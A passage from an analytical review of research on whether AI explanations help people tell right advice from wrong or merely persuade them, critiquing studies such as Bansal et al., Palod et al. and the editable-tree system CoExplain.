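People with useful explanations made smaller errors in the test than people with empty ones, and earned larger bonuses than either of the other groups. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction was also almost uncorrelated with test errors (r = −0.07). A developer who chose between these explanations based on user satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the useful ones.

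The result only partly supports the persuasion view. All the recommended ages were correct, so the experiment measured learning and couldn't be used to test whether empty explanations lead people to accept wrong recommendations. The group with empty explanations was also about as satisfied with its practice session as the group with none, although the researchers had predicted otherwise.

The earlier studies that Shymanski and colleagues summarise are just as mixed. Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations raised trust in a system recommending healthy choices as much as real ones did. Pias and colleagues found that empty explanations made people agree with an AI classifier more often, but Liu found that they raised trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. Chromik and colleagues come closest to testing the feeling of understanding. Their participants rated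 their understanding highly after seeing explanations of individual outputs, then lowered the rating after trying to answer questions about the system.

### From highlighted reviews to chatbot answers

Bansal and colleagues ran the experiments that did most to establish this view. Earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but in them the AI alone was more accurate than people working with or without it, so anything that made people defer to it would have helped. Bansal's group chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. About 100 people completed the task with each way of displaying the AI's output.

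Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the law school questions, the researchers wrote short arguments. The preparation book they used as a source explained only the right answers, so they wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong options.

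Explanations did not raise overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, for example, people scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighting. But on beer reviews and law school questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one point on those would offset a loss of about five points on the other eight. The evidence about AI errors comes from only eight beer reviews and seven law school questions, and the researchers report significance tests only for overall accuracy.

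The result was reversed for book reviews. When the AI was wrong about them, people with highlighting did about five points better than people without it. The researchers point out that most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews, and that the software told them after every review whether they had been right. Some participants said they stopped relying on the AI after a couple of bad answers. Explanations may lose their persuasive effect when errors are obvious and feedback is immediate, but loan officers rarely work under those conditions.

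Participants' descriptions of how they worked also suggest that they seldom used explanations to check the AI. In a sample of these descriptions, 42% of participants who had seen explanations mentioned using them, often to read faster, while 5% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several forms of explanation in a game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. Explanations did not reduce errors from excessive reliance, and sometimes increased them. They also shortened the task and often made people more accurate. The formula above shows how these results can occur together. If the AI is usually right, people who accept more of its advice will score higher and finish sooner, but will also accept more of its errors. Errors from excessive reliance should have fallen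 if people worked faster because the explanations made checking easier, as the cost-benefit account from the maze experiments would predict.

Kim and colleagues studied the same question with language models. Their 308 participants each answered eight obscure yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before answering, they saw an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. The AI's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither, and each participant saw all four combinations.

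| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones in the first row because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. On average across the displays with and without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers from 70% to 79% and of wrong answers from 73% to 80%. Accuracy rose by about one point. This is very close to what we would see if explanations only persuaded people to accept answers, whether right or wrong, and it is the best evidence for that view in these studies.

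The design may have exaggerated the effect somewhat. Everyone saw answers both with and without explanations, so an answer without one would have looked incomplete by comparison. The participants also had little knowledge of their own to check the text against.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its own population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of the other explained wrong answers. Some readers evidently noticed the contradictions, as researchers who expect explanations to expose errors would hope, but most still accepted the answers.

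### Five ways to show an answer to an exam question

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how people judge AI answers when they have almost nothing but the explanation to go on. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants could follow the vocabulary but could rarely solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

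The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by a different model. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, which the researchers got by asking another model to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

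| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", making people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right. They add that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

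Their own figures don't support this. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 percentage points. If the judgements are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that increase is roughly −10 to +18 points. Reasoning traces didn't change acceptance of wrong answers. Both displays raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points, which widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers and improved accuracy. The gap was as wide with traces as with two-sided explanations. With summaries, too, users accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, a combination that the researchers credit to two-sided explanations alone.

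They also say that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But that share was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answer. It was 43.9% for one-sided explanations and 41.9% for traces. The researchers attribute the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer shown alone. If people judge better when they also have something to read, though, the text must contain information that helps them.

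Every significance test compares a display with the two-sided explanation, so none of them tests whether one-sided explanations are worse than no explanation. One-sided explanations do seem worse than two-sided ones, since the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with them (95% interval 1.1 to 2.7). The evidence that two-sided explanations are better than the answer alone is weaker. People were more accurate with two-sided explanations in the main statistical model, but the drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% with the answer alone to 46.9%, could be due to chance.

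Some of the detailed results fit the persuasion view better. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, those with one-sided explanations judged 51.2% of answers correctly, little better than chance. One-sided explanations were also the most popular. People said these explanations helped show how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for traces, even though the traces came from R1's own run and a separate model wrote the explanations afterwards.

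People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were right less often with helpful traces (55.8%) than with unhelpful ones (66.7%). They rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already agreed with the answer. Still, more than half of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, which suggests that a muddled trace served as a warning, and tidying it up could remove that warning. Summaries did come with a smaller gap than full traces, but the difference was not large enough to rule out chance in a study of this size.

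### Remedies that keep the explanation fixed

If explanations mislead people by presenting only the evidence for the AI's answer, the obvious remedy is to present the evidence against it too. Bansal's group tried this with a display that also highlighted the words that counted against the answer. A pilot study with beer reviews suggested that this reduced overreliance but helped less when the AI was right, so the researchers built an "adaptive" display that showed the opposing evidence only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those low-confidence cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. One reason may be that the display did nothing about errors the AI made with high confidence.

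Two-sided explanations from a language model can also raise unfounded doubts about correct answers. In one of Palod's examples, R1 had solved an integral correctly, but the arguments against its answer listed mistakes that somebody might make, such as working out one term as −1 instead of 1, without identifying any such mistake in the solution. A reader who can't do the integral has no good way to tell these warnings from a real fault. Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem immediately were right in 61.5% of their judgements with two-sided explanations and 80.0% with the answer alone. The first figure may be based on as few as 13 judgements, so it is only weak evidence that unfounded doubts can mislead people who already know the answer.

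The main drawback of two-sided explanations is that people reject more right answers. Compared with one-sided explanations, they cut acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 percentage points and acceptance of right answers by 6.3. Half the answers were wrong, so the benefit outweighed the drawback. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would accept 11 fewer errors and reject 57 more right answers in every 1,000. Two-sided explanations would then be worthwhile only if accepting an error were at least five times as harmful as rejecting a right answer. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the benefit and drawback would balance at an AI accuracy of about 64%. People would probably behave differently with a more reliable AI, so these figures show the direction of the trade-off better than its size.

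Sources did better in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, on their own reducing acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raising acceptance of right ones by 6. But adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers back up from 68.2% to 76.9%, and participants rated that combination as the better basis for acting on an answer. Sources help only if people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. Those who opened a source took about twice as long over the question. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when people had sources but didn't open them. The researchers had checked that every source was real and relevant, which users of ordinary chatbots can't count on.

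A third remedy changes the procedure around the explanation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept advice, such as requiring users to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. These reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations alone did. However, there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a design and how much they trusted and preferred it. The benefits also went mainly to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy mental effort. A bank that adopted such a system might therefore help loan officers who were already inclined to check the AI's advice but frustrate the others.

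However, lower overreliance alone doesn't show that forcing works. Bo and colleagues found that other interventions for language-model advice reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance.

Matschak and colleagues recommend that users commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, be reminded that the final decision is theirs, and be required to justify any change of mind. They did not compare these safeguards with a display that lacked them. Everyone in their car-price experiment answered before seeing the AI's answer, and 47% still switched from a right answer to a wrong one at least once.

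## The view that users must be able to edit the explanation

Providing sources, giving two-sided explanations and requiring users to answer first don't change the model. Suppose the decision tree behind the bank's valuations has a branch in which an extra bedroom lowers the estimated price of a large house. A loan officer who thinks that branch is absurd can override its valuations one at a time, but can't change the branch.

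In *Editable XAI*, a study by Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), one participant could read a tree for house prices but not change it, and complained that more bedrooms "made it low when logically it should be high". Chen and colleagues argue that such mismatches lead to distrust, errors and extra checking, and persist as long as explanations are read-only.

Their remedy is to let users rewrite the explanation and to update the model to match. They expect that the model will then apply the user's knowledge in later cases, and that users will understand the model better because they wrote its rules. The second claim draws on the generation effect: people tend to remember material better if they produce it than if they only read it.

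*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) supports the complaint about read-only explanations. When people want to challenge an automated decision about themselves, standard explanations, including LIME, can show them that the system makes errors in similar cases, but don't give them sufficient grounds to overturn the decision. The paper identifies evidence that would be sufficient, such as an incorrect fact in the person's record or an overriding consideration that the system neglected.

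But rewriting a model's rules would not fix either of those. The system wrongly counted a paved yard as a garden, so the officer should correct the record. A new rule about gardens would misprice houses that have them. The system also did not consider the flooded cellar. Users of CoExplain, the editor that Chen and colleagues built, can write rules only about attributes in the data, so the bank would first have to start recording floods. Editing suits errors in which the model has the relevant facts but draws the wrong conclusion from them, as with the bedrooms.

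### What people wanted from a rule editor

Before designing CoExplain, Chen and colleagues gave 14 people from a local university a basic tool for writing decision trees. In hour-long video calls, each participant wrote trees for three tasks: predicting whether a person's income, a house's price, or a patient's risk of heart disease was high or low. They received a guideline tree for each task as background knowledge, and could see how accurate their own tree was as they worked.

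Most people preferred rules that made sense to them, even though the guideline trees were more accurate. One said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". They still wanted their trees to be accurate, but often got stuck. Some made small changes for several rounds, then gave up and started again. Many didn't know where to put a threshold, such as the blood pressure at which risk becomes high. Others felt their tree was incomplete but couldn't tell which branch to improve.

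The researchers concluded that an editor should suggest better thresholds and structures but let users limit how far the suggestions depart from what they wrote.

### How CoExplain turns a network into a tree and back

CoExplain predicts with a neural network and shows the user a decision tree. It produces the tree by distillation, which means training the tree to reproduce the network's answers instead of the true ones. In the main study, the trees had at most four levels of questions and agreed with their networks in about 97% of cases.

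When a user writes a tree, the software works in the other direction and builds a network with the same logic. For example, a user might write this rule for house prices:

- If the floor area is at least 150 square metres, the price is high.
- If the floor area is smaller but the construction grade is at least 9, the price is high.
- Otherwise, the price is low.

The network's first layer has two units for each question, one for "yes" and one for "no". A house with 120 square metres and a grade of 10 gives these values:

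| Unit | Test | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 120 − 150 ≥ 0 | 0 |
| Small | 150 − 120 > 0 | 1 |
| Good grade | 10 − 9 ≥ 0 | 1 |
| Poor grade | 9 − 10 > 0 | 0 |

The second layer combines the conditions along each path through the tree. If two conditions have the values p and q, then

p AND q = max(0, p + q − 1)

which equals 1 only when both are 1. "Small and good grade" is therefore max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1, and "small and poor grade" is max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The path for large houses has only one condition, so its value of 0 passes through unchanged.

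The last layer combines all the paths that end in the same answer:

p₁ OR p₂ OR … = min(1, p₁ + p₂ + …)

Two paths lead to "high", with values of 0 and 1, so the output for "high" is min(1, 0 + 1) = 1. The only path to "low" has a value of 0, so the network outputs "high", as the tree does.

In this example, each first-layer unit jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold. CoExplain replaces the jump with an S-shaped curve because training requires that a small change in a threshold produce a small change in the output. With these curves, the network can disagree with the tree near a threshold, although Chen and colleagues describe the conversion from tree to network as exact. For example, using the published weights, with floor area in square metres, the network scores a house of 149.6 square metres and grade 8 at about 0.40 for "high" and 0.33 for "low", but the user's rule puts it in "low". Steeper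 curves would limit such disagreements to houses even closer to the threshold.

Once the user's tree has been converted into a network, CoExplain can improve it by training it on data. The more limited option adjusts only the thresholds, so a threshold of 150 square metres might become 158, and users can lock any threshold they want to keep. The more extensive option retrains the whole network, including spare units that start with weights of zero and can become new conditions. CoExplain then distils a new tree from the retrained network.

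Unrestricted retraining could discard everything the user wrote. To prevent this, CoExplain's loss, which is the quantity that training minimises, has three parts:

L = L_data(ŷ, y) + λ_b L_behaviour(ỹ, ỹ′) + λ_t L_topology(d̂, d)

L_data is large when the network's predictions, ŷ, differ from the true answers, y. L_behaviour is large when the new tree's predictions, ỹ, differ from those of the user's tree, ỹ′. L_topology measures how much the two trees differ in structure, using the tree edit distance, d, which is the number of insertions, deletions and updates needed to turn one tree into the other. Users set the weights λ_b and λ_t with two sliders, and higher settings are meant to keep the AI's suggestions closer to the user's own tree.

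The software counts the tree edit distance outside the network, so training can't use it directly to adjust the weights. Chen and colleagues therefore train a second model to estimate the distance from the network's weights, and call this estimate d̂. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) had similarly estimated a tree's average path length from the weights and penalised long paths, to produce networks that small trees could describe. But in CoExplain's published loss, L_topology is the squared difference between the estimated distance and the real one. Minimising that makes the estimate more accurate without bringing the trees closer together. The formula has no term that penalises the distance itself, though the software may well do so.

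Users see the AI's version beside their own, with the accuracy of each, and can accept all or part of it. One participant's first tree for the income task was 66.0% accurate, and the AI's version was 71.8%. The participant accepted that version and edited it, which lowered its accuracy to 68.6%. The AI's next version raised it to 71.9%. After one more round, the participant accepted the AI's final version, which was 73.8% accurate.

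### Readers and editors compared

The main study had 43 participants, aged 19 to 30, from a local university. Fifteen could only read the AI's tree, 14 wrote and edited a tree without help, and 14 used CoExplain. All did the same three tasks as in the preliminary study.

The researchers created a conflict between what participants knew and what the AI had learned. They split the income and heart-disease data by gender, and the house data by whether the house was more than 50 years old. They trained the AI on one part of each dataset and derived the guideline tree from the other, then taught that tree to every participant.

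The main test was forward simulation, in which participants predicted the AI's answer in 20 cases per task, first without seeing its tree and then with it. After each case, they saw the AI's answer and the true one, and editors could revise their tree. The table shows how often participants predicted correctly without and with the tree.

| Task | Read-only | Unaided editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
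| Income | 66.6%, 77.1% | 80.6%, 87.5% | 81.4%, 91.9% |
| House price | 61.6%, 61.9% | 82.5%, 89.6% | 80.6%, 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5%, 74.4% | 89.2%, 92.8% | 84.4%, 93.9% |

Both groups of editors did much better than the readers, and there was no significant difference between the two. The researchers also measured the models that each group ended up with, and how much work the editing took:

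| | Read-only | Unaided editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the AI's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits separating the tree from the guideline tree | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Editing operations | – | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Editing time (minutes) | – | 7.18 | 3.36 |

Unaided editing lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points on the data the AI was built for, leaving the model not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The AI's help recovered about half of that loss and cut editing time by 53%. Chen and colleagues describe CoExplain's performance as "near-optimal", which overstates the result, because the model was still nine points less accurate than the unedited one.

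In return, the edited models did better on the guideline data. The differences there look large, but the type of explanation had no statistically significant overall effect, and results varied considerably between tasks.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the cases the model will be used for. If the averages in the table held, the CoExplain models would beat the unedited ones once about 26% of cases resembled the guideline data. For models edited without help, the threshold would be about 47%. A bank whose new cases nearly all resembled its old ones would do better not to edit the model.

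Chen and colleagues also compared editing with retraining a model on newly labelled cases. On the heart-disease task, a simulated person had to label 148 of 460 cases before the retrained model matched the average CoExplain user's model. At 6.6 seconds a label, that would take about 16 minutes. The comparison is biased towards editing, however, because CoExplain users started with the guideline tree, while the retrained model had to infer it from the simulated person's labels.

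### Did writing the rules teach people how the model works?

Editors had an advantage in forward simulation because they were predicting a model they had largely written themselves. One editor said, "I know which indicators will lead to which results". Readers had just learned information that conflicted with the data behind their model, which someone else had trained.

*Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) combined experiments on the generation effect in which two groups studied the same text. One group read it, while the other had to fill in missing letters or put scrambled sentences in order. The second group learned more, by 0.41 standard deviations on average, or 0.28 after Schindler and Richter adjusted for small studies with weak results that seemed to be missing from the literature. *The generation effect* (2007), an earlier review of 86 studies, found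 a benefit of 0.40.

The editors outperformed the readers by a far larger margin, 0.87 to 2.01 standard deviations across the three tasks. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those from text learning, but a gap this size suggests that something besides the act of writing contributed. The content of the trees is a likely cause. All participants had learned the guideline tree, and the unaided editors' trees were only about three edits away from it on average, while the tree that the readers had to predict was about 14 edits away.

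Unfamiliar content doesn't explain everything, though. Readers who predicted the AI's answers about house prices with its tree on the screen were right only 61.9% of the time. The trees for that task matched their networks in 96.8% of cases, so anyone who traced each house through the tree would have scored close to 97% without remembering anything. The readers evidently didn't do this. Some may have predicted what they thought the right answer was, especially as the instructions warned that the AI could be wrong and told people to use their own judgement. Whatever the reason, giving people an accurate, readable tree did not get them to use it, which is probably the study's best evidence against read-only explanations.

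Chen and colleagues also say that editors gained more than readers from seeing the tree, but this was true only for house prices. On the heart-disease task, readers improved by 13.9 points when the tree appeared, compared with 3.6 for unaided editors and 9.5 for CoExplain users, though the editors had less room to improve.

The researchers also may not have assigned participants to tools at random, although they say they did. They report that the main results include the forward-simulation data from the preliminary study, and the 14 people in that study have the same labels, E1 to E14, as the 14 unaided editors. The unaided editors therefore appear to be the people whose comments shaped CoExplain's design, in which case the assignment can't have been random.

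A fairer test of whether people learn by writing would pair each editor with a reader who studies the editor's finished tree. If the editors still predicted the model's decisions better than the readers did, the advantage would come from the writing itself.

### Predicting the AI is different from catching its errors

The study did not measure overreliance, because participants only had to predict the AI's answer. They never had to decide for themselves, while seeing its advice, whether someone's income was high or low.

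Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from tasks in which people predict an AI's output carry over to tasks in which they make decisions with its help. Participants saw photographs of meals. Some predicted the AI's verdict on the fat content, and others judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. The explanations either showed similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. People predicting the AI's verdict preferred and trusted the similar meals. Those judging the fat content preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they recognised the AI's errors better with the similar meals. A designer who relied on the prediction task would have been wrong about which explanation decision-makers would trust.

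Editing may also create a risk of overreliance that read-only explanations don't have. Suppose a loan officer and an AI each misjudge 20 of every 100 houses in a yes-or-no task, and their errors are unrelated. The AI will correctly judge 16 of the 20 houses the officer gets wrong, and each disagreement gives the officer a reason to look again. If the officer edits the AI to follow the officer's own reasoning, it will make the same 20 errors, and the two won't disagree about any of them.

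Some participants treated agreement as a sign of quality. One CoExplain user noted that the AI's predictions matched their own and concluded, "I can trust AI's prediction". Chen and colleagues accept that matching the user's reasoning isn't always good, since if a user lacks knowledge or misreads a rule, the AI can reinforce the mistake.

### Whose knowledge should the model follow?

The case for editing is strongest when the user knows something true that the model has missed. The study did not reproduce that situation. The researchers gave participants their knowledge, which was accurate for one part of the data and much less accurate for the other.

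The paper also describes the two parts of the data in conflicting ways. In the list of measures, the guideline data is the target domain that the user wants the AI to fit, so moving the model towards it counts as success. In the appendix, the guideline data stands for "partial, textbook-like knowledge", and the AI's training data stands for the real world. If the appendix is right, the editors made the model fit textbook knowledge more closely but the real world less closely.

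Distance from the guideline tree is also a poor measure of success because editors started from that tree, so someone who changed nothing would have received a perfect score of zero. Closeness to the guideline doesn't show that a tree reflects its creator's beliefs either, since at least one person in the preliminary study rejected the guideline because it didn't make sense to them.

Chen and colleagues say that when users are wrong, the AI can use data to correct a bad rule or suggest a better one, because the person and the AI work on the same tree. They call this a partial safeguard and add that overconfident users may still insist on wrong rules.

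The safeguard works only if the data is more reliable than the user. If the officer adds a sound rule that past sales don't support, perhaps because the market has changed, retraining will tend to weaken or remove it. The software can't distinguish this from a case where the officer is mistaken. The officer, whose judgement is in question, therefore has to decide, using the sliders and the "accept" button.

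### Accepting the AI's edits

CoExplain users accepted 89.74% of the AI's suggested edits. The researchers present this as a sign that the suggestions were easy to control and fitted people's own rules, but it could equally be a sign of deference to the AI. A participant whose trees kept losing the age attribute decided that "maybe I should just follow the AI and see". Another didn't insist on their own structure because "the AI will just give me a better one".

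Accepting most suggestions may have been sensible, because the screen showed the accuracy of both trees and the AI's version often scored higher. Participants also objected to some changes, such as the removal of bedrooms and bathrooms from a house-price tree. But the researchers did not deliberately include bad suggestions, so we can't tell how many of them users would have accepted.

Being able to edit an algorithm's output may itself make people more likely to accept it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when the researchers allowed only very small modifications. They also forecast better as a result, but the same tendency would do harm with a worse algorithm.

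Correcting a system can also reduce people's trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, found that people who redrew the boxes an AI had placed around objects in images trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. They found no such effect when people adjusted the list of words that best identified a text's topic, which is a more subjective task. Writing rules for house prices falls between these tasks, because the prices are facts but people can reasonably disagree about which attributes to put first.

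Chen and colleagues warn that users may still rely too much on the AI's suggestions. They argue that showing the reasoning and marking each correction reduces this risk but "cannot resolve" it entirely, and that designers will need further safeguards. They also note that their users wrote rules before seeing the AI's suggestions. An editor that opened with the AI's tree would save time, but might bias people towards it from the start.

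### Larger models and other kinds of data

CoExplain works on small tables of facts, with four or five attributes per case in the study. Chen and colleagues say that it doesn't directly extend to images, sound or language, and that a tree leaves out some of what a network has learned. They suggest first converting other data into attributes that people recognise. As a demonstration, they extracted measurements such as heart rate from recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and trained networks to follow nine sets of rules from a medical textbook. The result was 92% accurate across 21 diagnoses, but the rules came from the textbook instead of a human editor, so no clinician tried to change anything.

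Other researchers have built editable systems around language models. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, ask a language model which factors matter to a decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and how likely approval would be under many combinations of those factors. They turn the answers into a formula with a weight for each factor, which users can change. In one example, setting the weight for credit history to zero raised an applicant's chance of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. A zero weight guarantees that the formula ignores credit history, whereas telling a language model to ignore it in a prompt does not guarantee that it will. However, the language model still reads each application and decides which factors apply, and changing the weights can't correct a misreading.

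*SemTree* (2026) keeps the decision tree but has an AI judge answer the tree's questions about written material, so that a reviewer can trace a wrong decision to the condition that failed. In one session, an AI editor rebuilt a branch and improved the tree's score, then made another change and undid it after the score fell. A log of every step lets a person decide which changes to keep, though the AI editor supplied the knowledge behind them.

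People's capacity to read rules may limit editing more than computing power does. A full tree with ten levels has 1,023 questions. Chen and colleagues calculate that this tree would correspond to a network of 20,460 units, which a computer can handle easily. But few loan officers would read that many questions, let alone find the one that misprices large houses. The researchers suggest dividing big models into modules that people could edit separately, and leave designing and testing them to future work.

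## Do explanations help people tell right advice from wrong?

Explanations that expose mistakes and explanations that merely persuade can both increase acceptance of right advice. But when the AI is wrong, explanations that expose mistakes should reduce acceptance of its advice, while those that merely persuade should increase it. Acceptance rates for wrong advice are therefore the most important figures, but they are often based on a hundred judgements or fewer because most experiments contain fewer wrong answers than right ones.

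### Visual puzzles and law questions

Cohen and colleagues got opposite results from two tasks. In the first version of their paper, *The Persuasion Paradox*, they argued that fluent explanations raise people's confidence and reliance without reliably making them more accurate. In the revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, they conclude that no single kind of support was best throughout.

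In the first task, students solved visual puzzles by picking the missing panel of a three-by-three grid of shapes from eight options. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each step. The explanation was either a paragraph written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the areas that most affected the AI's output.

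| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The explanations made students more confident but no more accurate, and didn't lead them to accept more wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues looked at 206 decisions in which a student had at first disagreed with the AI. When the AI was wrong, the share of students' answers that were right was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, the share fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference of three answers. The students mostly seem to have become more confident in what they had already decided.

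In a second experiment, 100 students each worked on ten hard puzzles, and each group of 20 saw one type of display. Another 80 students answered ten questions from the US law school admission test. In both tasks, the AI was right six times out of ten. Instead of an explanation, some groups saw the probability that the AI assigned to each option.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement with right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
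|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law questions | Rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law questions | Experts' explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The puzzle results are weaker evidence for persuasion than they look. Students given rationales recovered from 13 of 80 errors, and students given probabilities recovered from 30 of 80, but the differences in recovery narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). The first version of the paper reported a highly significant difference, apparently because its test treated an automated policy, calculated from the probability group's own answers, as another group of people.

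Another weakness of the comparison is that students in the two groups saw different mistakes. The researchers chose the ten puzzles separately for each display. The rationales came with answers from Claude, and the probabilities came with answers from a neural network trained on such puzzles. The network's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

In the law questions, rationales raised agreement with right answers by 27 percentage points and recovery from wrong ones by 20. We would expect both to rise if explanations help people check answers, and this is the largest such improvement in any of these experiments with text.

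Cohen and colleagues suggest the format of the explanation may account for the contrast. A student has to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture, whereas a law question and its rationale are both text. They add that the tasks, models and explanations all differed, so their experiments can't isolate the cause.

Another possible cause is that the researchers gave the two models different instructions. For the puzzles, they asked Claude to explain the answer it chose. For the law questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 to briefly explain each of the four options, so students could read about the right option even when the AI chose a wrong one. This resembles Fok and Weld's idea of drawing the routes to all of a maze's exits. The law result may therefore support comparing the options more than justifying one of them.

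### Used-car prices

The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* was larger and used an AI that was right more often. In it, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether 16 used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. They saw photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1, which agreed with three car experts on 75% of the cars.

Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of all decisions. Overrides of wrong advice made up 9.7 percentage points of this and overrides of right advice 20.8. Since 25% of the advice was wrong and 75% was right, people overrode:

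- 9.7 ÷ 25 = 39% of wrong advice
- 20.8 ÷ 75 = 28% of right advice

They could therefore tell wrong advice from right to some extent, but not well enough to justify overriding the advice so often. Their average accuracy was about 64%, whereas accepting every verdict would have given them 75%.

Half the participants also saw a short explanation. It raised acceptance of right advice by 4.7 percentage points, to 74.6%, and acceptance of wrong advice by 2.3 points, which could be chance. The gap between the two rates grew by 2.4 points, with a 95% interval of about −5 to +9 points if we treat the judgements as independent. The explanations may have only made people more likely to accept any advice, or they may have usefully improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

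Overall accuracy rose by about three points with explanations, but this doesn't show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. They also accepted about four points more of the advice, counting right and wrong advice together. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, that increase in acceptance alone adds about two points to accuracy.

Another part of the experiment gave clearer evidence of persuasion. Half the participants saw two extra verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. When these agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both cases, but people apparently took agreement between two verdicts from the same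 model as independent confirmation.

Participants earned a fixed fee and never found out whether they had been right, so they had little reason to check the advice and no chance to learn from their mistakes. In the maze experiments, by contrast, higher pay for right answers reduced overreliance.

### Explanations with the evidence alongside

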